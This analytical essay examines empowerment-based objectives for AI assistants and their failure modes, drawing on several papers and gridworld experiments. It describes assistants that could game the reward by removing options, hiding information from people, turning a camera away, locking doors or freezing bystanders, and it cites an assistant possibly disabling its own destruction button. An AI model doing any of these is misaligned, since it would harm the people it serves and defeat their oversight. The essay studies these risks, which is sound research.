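Influence can't exceed the entropy of the human's choice. Even on a perfectly dry floor, someone who goes left at the junction 95% of the time would have an effective empowerment of at most 0.199 nats, while someone who chose evenly would score 0.693. On the slippery floor, their scores are 0.080 and 0.368.

An assistant could therefore gain by making the human less decided. Suppose the human goes left because the left-hand room has a coffee machine. If the assistant removes the machine from the building, the human has no reason to prefer either room and chooses each equally often. Their measured influence more than quadruples, even though they can no longer get coffee. Keeping the human from finding out which room has the machine would have the same effect. The ESR experiments measured the human's reward and did not look for this behaviour, so it is a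 prediction from the objective that no one has observed.

The objection applies only to people whose choices can be predicted from the state, a narrower group than people with a firm goal. A human who has a firm goal every day still gets the full score of 0.368 if the goal is the left-hand room on half the days and nothing in the state shows which. The score falls when they want the same thing every time or when the state reveals their goal, which is more likely if the state is more detailed. The theorem in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses a version of effective empowerment that accounts for everything the human has done so far. Under that version, someone who has gone left twenty times in a row scores low on the next choice, however freely they make it.

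Measuring actual behaviour has the advantage of directing help towards what the human tends to pursue. Suppose an assistant can clear either the path to a kitchen, where the human makes a different meal each day, or the path to a cellar with twenty alcoves that they never visit. Channel capacity could favour the cellar, but effective empowerment assigns the cellar no value because the human never goes there.

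But people also leave options unused because they don't know about them or haven't needed them yet. If the assistant unlocks a door that the human has stopped trying, the measured benefit is zero, at least until the human tries it again. A fire exit adds nothing to measured influence unless the recordings include fires. ESR can correct the first mistake if the human explores during training, but it cannot learn about an emergency that never happened.

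### Counting the goals a person could reach

Some newer measures do not depend on what the human currently tends to do. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals that a person could reach if they tried:

power = log₂ Σ V(g)², summed over the possible goals g

V(g) is the probability that the human would reach goal g if they were pursuing it. Squaring it gives more weight to goals the human can reach reliably. Two goals that the human can each reach with certainty score 1 bit, while four goals that they can each reach half the time score 0 bits.

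At the junction, a human can reach whichever room they want 90% of the time, so their power is log₂(0.81 + 0.81), or about 0.70 bits. This value doesn't depend on which room they usually want. If someone secretly swaps the exits, each probability falls to 0.1 and the power falls to −5.6 bits, provided the assistant's model of the human includes the mistaken belief. Mutual information stays the same after the swap.

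This measure requires a list of possible goals, a model of the environment and a model of how the human would act on each goal. The assistant never guesses which goal is real, but it needs the sort of human model that ESR was designed to avoid. That model lets the measure allow for human error. If a Boltzmann-rational human chooses from a menu on which every option meets a different goal, their power is highest with about e^β − 1 options, or six when β = 2. With more, the human picks the wrong one too often, but an assistant that maximised capacity would still keep adding options.

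*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives a similar measure from axioms and applies it to commands. If the human gives the wrong command 10% of the time and is patient, the assistant should ask for confirmation once before doing something irreversible. The paper adds that an assistant using discounted capacity "as in Myers et al." would obey immediately. That description doesn't quite fit ESR, which drops the maximum that defines capacity.

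The experimental evidence is limited. In a small gridworld with one human, Heitzig and Potham counted every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the assistant fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the human's way. They also list behaviour that people may not want. The assistant might disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive the human of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach more goals.

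### Goals that close off options

Some of the most important things people want leave them with fewer choices. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives the example of a family that has far fewer places to go on holiday after having a child. The paper lists this kind of conflict as perhaps the main safety risk of maximising empowerment, and offers no remedy.

Whether an ESR assistant would actually get in the family's way depends on how predictable they are. Take a couple who decide once whether to have a child. In each later year they choose a holiday at random, from ten destinations if they have no child and from two if they do. Let each step be a year, with γ = 0.9, and let the state record only whether they have a child and where they last went. The couple's total influence in nats is then:

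| | Assistant leaves the decision to them | Assistant prevents a child |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely to decide either way | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 98% certain to have a child | 0.15 | 0.33 |

The decision whether to have a child can be worth up to 0.693 nats because it affects every later state. A holiday affects only one year, so a free choice among ten destinations is worth just 0.037 nats. An assistant would therefore leave an undecided couple alone. For the couples who most want a child, the decision is nearly certain, so it carries little information and the lost holidays outweigh it. The assistant then does better by preventing them from having one.

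The estimates would change if the state recorded more of family life. Parents make many choices that shape a child's future, and the effects of these choices could easily outweigh those of the holidays. Whoever designs the state decides which of these effects the estimator measures.

ESR can also reward an assistant for making choices permanent. With γ = 0.9, total influence is 0.032 nats if the human can choose between the two rooms again at every step, and 0.368 nats if the first choice is permanent. The assistant therefore gains by locking the door after the first choice, even though the human loses every later choice.

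This happens because ESR measures the influence of one action at a time. Potential empowerment, as Ji and colleagues define it, avoids the problem here. A human in an unlocked building can still commit to either room at every step, so potential empowerment stays at 0.368 nats. It is zero once the door is locked.

### What the assistant can see

ESR has to observe the human's actions, so errors in those observations affect where the assistant leads the human. If a sensor confuses left and right 20% of the time, the measured influence at the junction falls from 0.368 to 0.120 nats, although the human can steer as well as before. An assistant trained on that signal is rewarded for keeping the human in places where the sensor works well, such as brightly lit rooms.

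The method also assumes that the human and the assistant share the same state. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might game the reward, but does not explain how. One way is to make the human's choices harder for the assistant to predict, which can raise the score. Suppose a sign at the junction shows which room has coffee today, each room has it on half the days, and the human follows the sign 95% of the time. If the assistant can see the sign, the human's choices are easy to predict and the score is 0.080. If the assistant turns its camera away from the sign, the same choices look like coin flips and the score is 0.368. The human's situation is the same in both cases, but the assistant earns more reward when it knows less about what they want.

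In the gridworld and Overcooked, the networks receive the complete grid, so the assistant has no camera to turn, but a robot in a home would have one. Computing the reward from a fixed camera that the robot can't move or block would prevent this trick, but not the sensor problem.

A separate check on whether the human gets what they want would also help. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose using interaction logs to compare how often people who pursue a goal attain it with how often chance would have produced the same result. At the junction, people attain their goal 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After someone swaps the exits, they attain it 10% of the time and the chance rate is still 50%, which reveals the problem. The logs would have to show what people were trying to do, which ESR does not need to know.

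### Choosing whom to empower

Negating the ESR reward produces an assistant that minimises a person's influence. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* suggests that someone could use this to handicap political opponents. Any reward can be negated, but a saboteur using ESR would only need to observe the victim's actions, while one who relied on reward inference would first have to work out what the victim wanted.

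Someone must also choose whom the assistant should empower. The paper assumes a single human, and notes that this is equivalent to empowering everyone other than the assistant as a group. A group score does not show how influence is divided among the members. If two people each control one lamp and switch it at random, their joint influence is 2 bits, and it is still 2 bits if one of them controls both lamps and the other controls nothing.

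*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* combines individual scores in a way that does depend on the division:

group power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ·I), summed over people

where I is one person's power in bits and ξ sets how strongly the formula protects the least powerful. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each score 0, while a split of 2 bits and none scores −0.32. Starting from 1 bit each, no gain for one person, however large, can make up for taking the other's last bit. This is a deliberate value judgement, and the paper acknowledges that such strong protection may seem extreme.

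### Harm to bystanders

An assistant that empowers one person can take influence away from someone else even when no sign is reversed. *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) raised this problem for care settings, where a patient's assistant may share a home with relatives and other carers. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* then measured it in Disempower-Grid, a set of gridworlds with an assistant, the human it helps and a bystander.

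The bystander's loss is defined by comparison with an assistant that acts at random:

loss = bystander's total influence with the random assistant − bystander's total influence with the trained assistant

The trained assistant disempowers the bystander if the loss is positive. A random assistant is a debatable baseline because it sometimes moves boxes out of a person's way by accident. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the trained assistant left the box where it was. That counts as disempowerment, although an assistant that did nothing would have had the same effect. The measured rates therefore combine active harm with failure to help.

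The researchers generated 400 layouts on a 5×5 grid, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. In each layout they trained one assistant to maximise the human's empowerment and another with a goal-inference objective. The human and the bystander both walked towards goals by the shortest route, and each got a new goal after reaching the last. The table shows how often the bystander lost influence:

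| What the assistant can do | Empowerment | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are at most 5 percentage points. The two objectives differ clearly only in the last two rows, where the assistant has the most power over the environment.

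These rates do not show how common the problem would be elsewhere. The program that generated the layouts put the human in a spot with few exits and placed boxes beside the human, so they always needed help. The definition also counts any loss above zero. If an assistant had no real effect on the bystander, noise in the estimates would produce a positive loss about half the time, so rates near 50% are weak evidence of a real effect by themselves. Noise is a much less likely explanation for the 96% rate.

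The assistants did harm in different ways. Under the empowerment objective, but not under goal inference, one that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another learned, though not in every run, to move boxes to form a narrow gap and stand in it.

### Why freezing the bystander pays

An assistant with the freezing ability could stop the bystander from moving for three steps at a time. Under goal inference, it did so repeatedly whenever the human was nearby. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* hypothesizes that the bystander's movements interfere with the human's progress towards the goal. Freezing the bystander would remove that interference, and the assistant is not penalized for it because its reward ignores the bystander. According to the appendix, the assistant trained on the human's goal could observe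 that goal directly, so better inference would not prevent this harm.

The empowerment assistant had less reason to freeze anyone because of how the program estimated the human's influence. For each action the human could take, the program simulated three steps and recorded where the human ended up. Everyone else moved at random during those steps, and so did the human after the first step. Because the simulated bystander moved at random regardless of what the assistant planned to do, holding the bystander still did little to raise the estimate.

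ESR's contrastive estimator has no such built-in assumption, because it learns from recordings of what actually happened, including any freezing. Suppose a bystander who gets in the way, rather than a slippery floor, causes the human's 10% failure rate at the junction. Freezing the bystander would raise the human's influence from 0.368 to 0.693 nats, and the recordings would reflect this increase. An ESR assistant could then learn to freeze people for much the same reason as the goal-inference assistant did. The 27% rate is evidence about empowerment with this three-step estimate, and may be too optimistic for ESR. Neither ESR environment included a bystander.

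### Counting the bystander too

One possible remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of the human's and the bystander's empowerment. The researchers tried this in 110 other layouts, where each person had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant trained only on the human's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, a far higher rate than in the main experiment. The joint objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest.

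Protecting the bystander also significantly increased the bystander's reward, but it significantly reduced the reward of the human the assistant was supposed to help. This result is more modest than the one Yang and colleagues announced in their earlier abstract, which described extensions of empowerment that help one person "without harming another".

The joint objective gave both people equal weight, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* acknowledges that there is no ground truth for choosing the weights. The objective also requires the assistant to know what actions each bystander can take, which becomes unrealistic in a crowded place. A plain sum has the same weakness as the group score for the two lamps, because it treats 2 bits for one person and none for the other as equal to 1 bit each. The formula in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* would penalise the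 unequal split, but Heitzig and Potham's gridworld had only one human, so their experiment did not test the formula when people's interests conflict.
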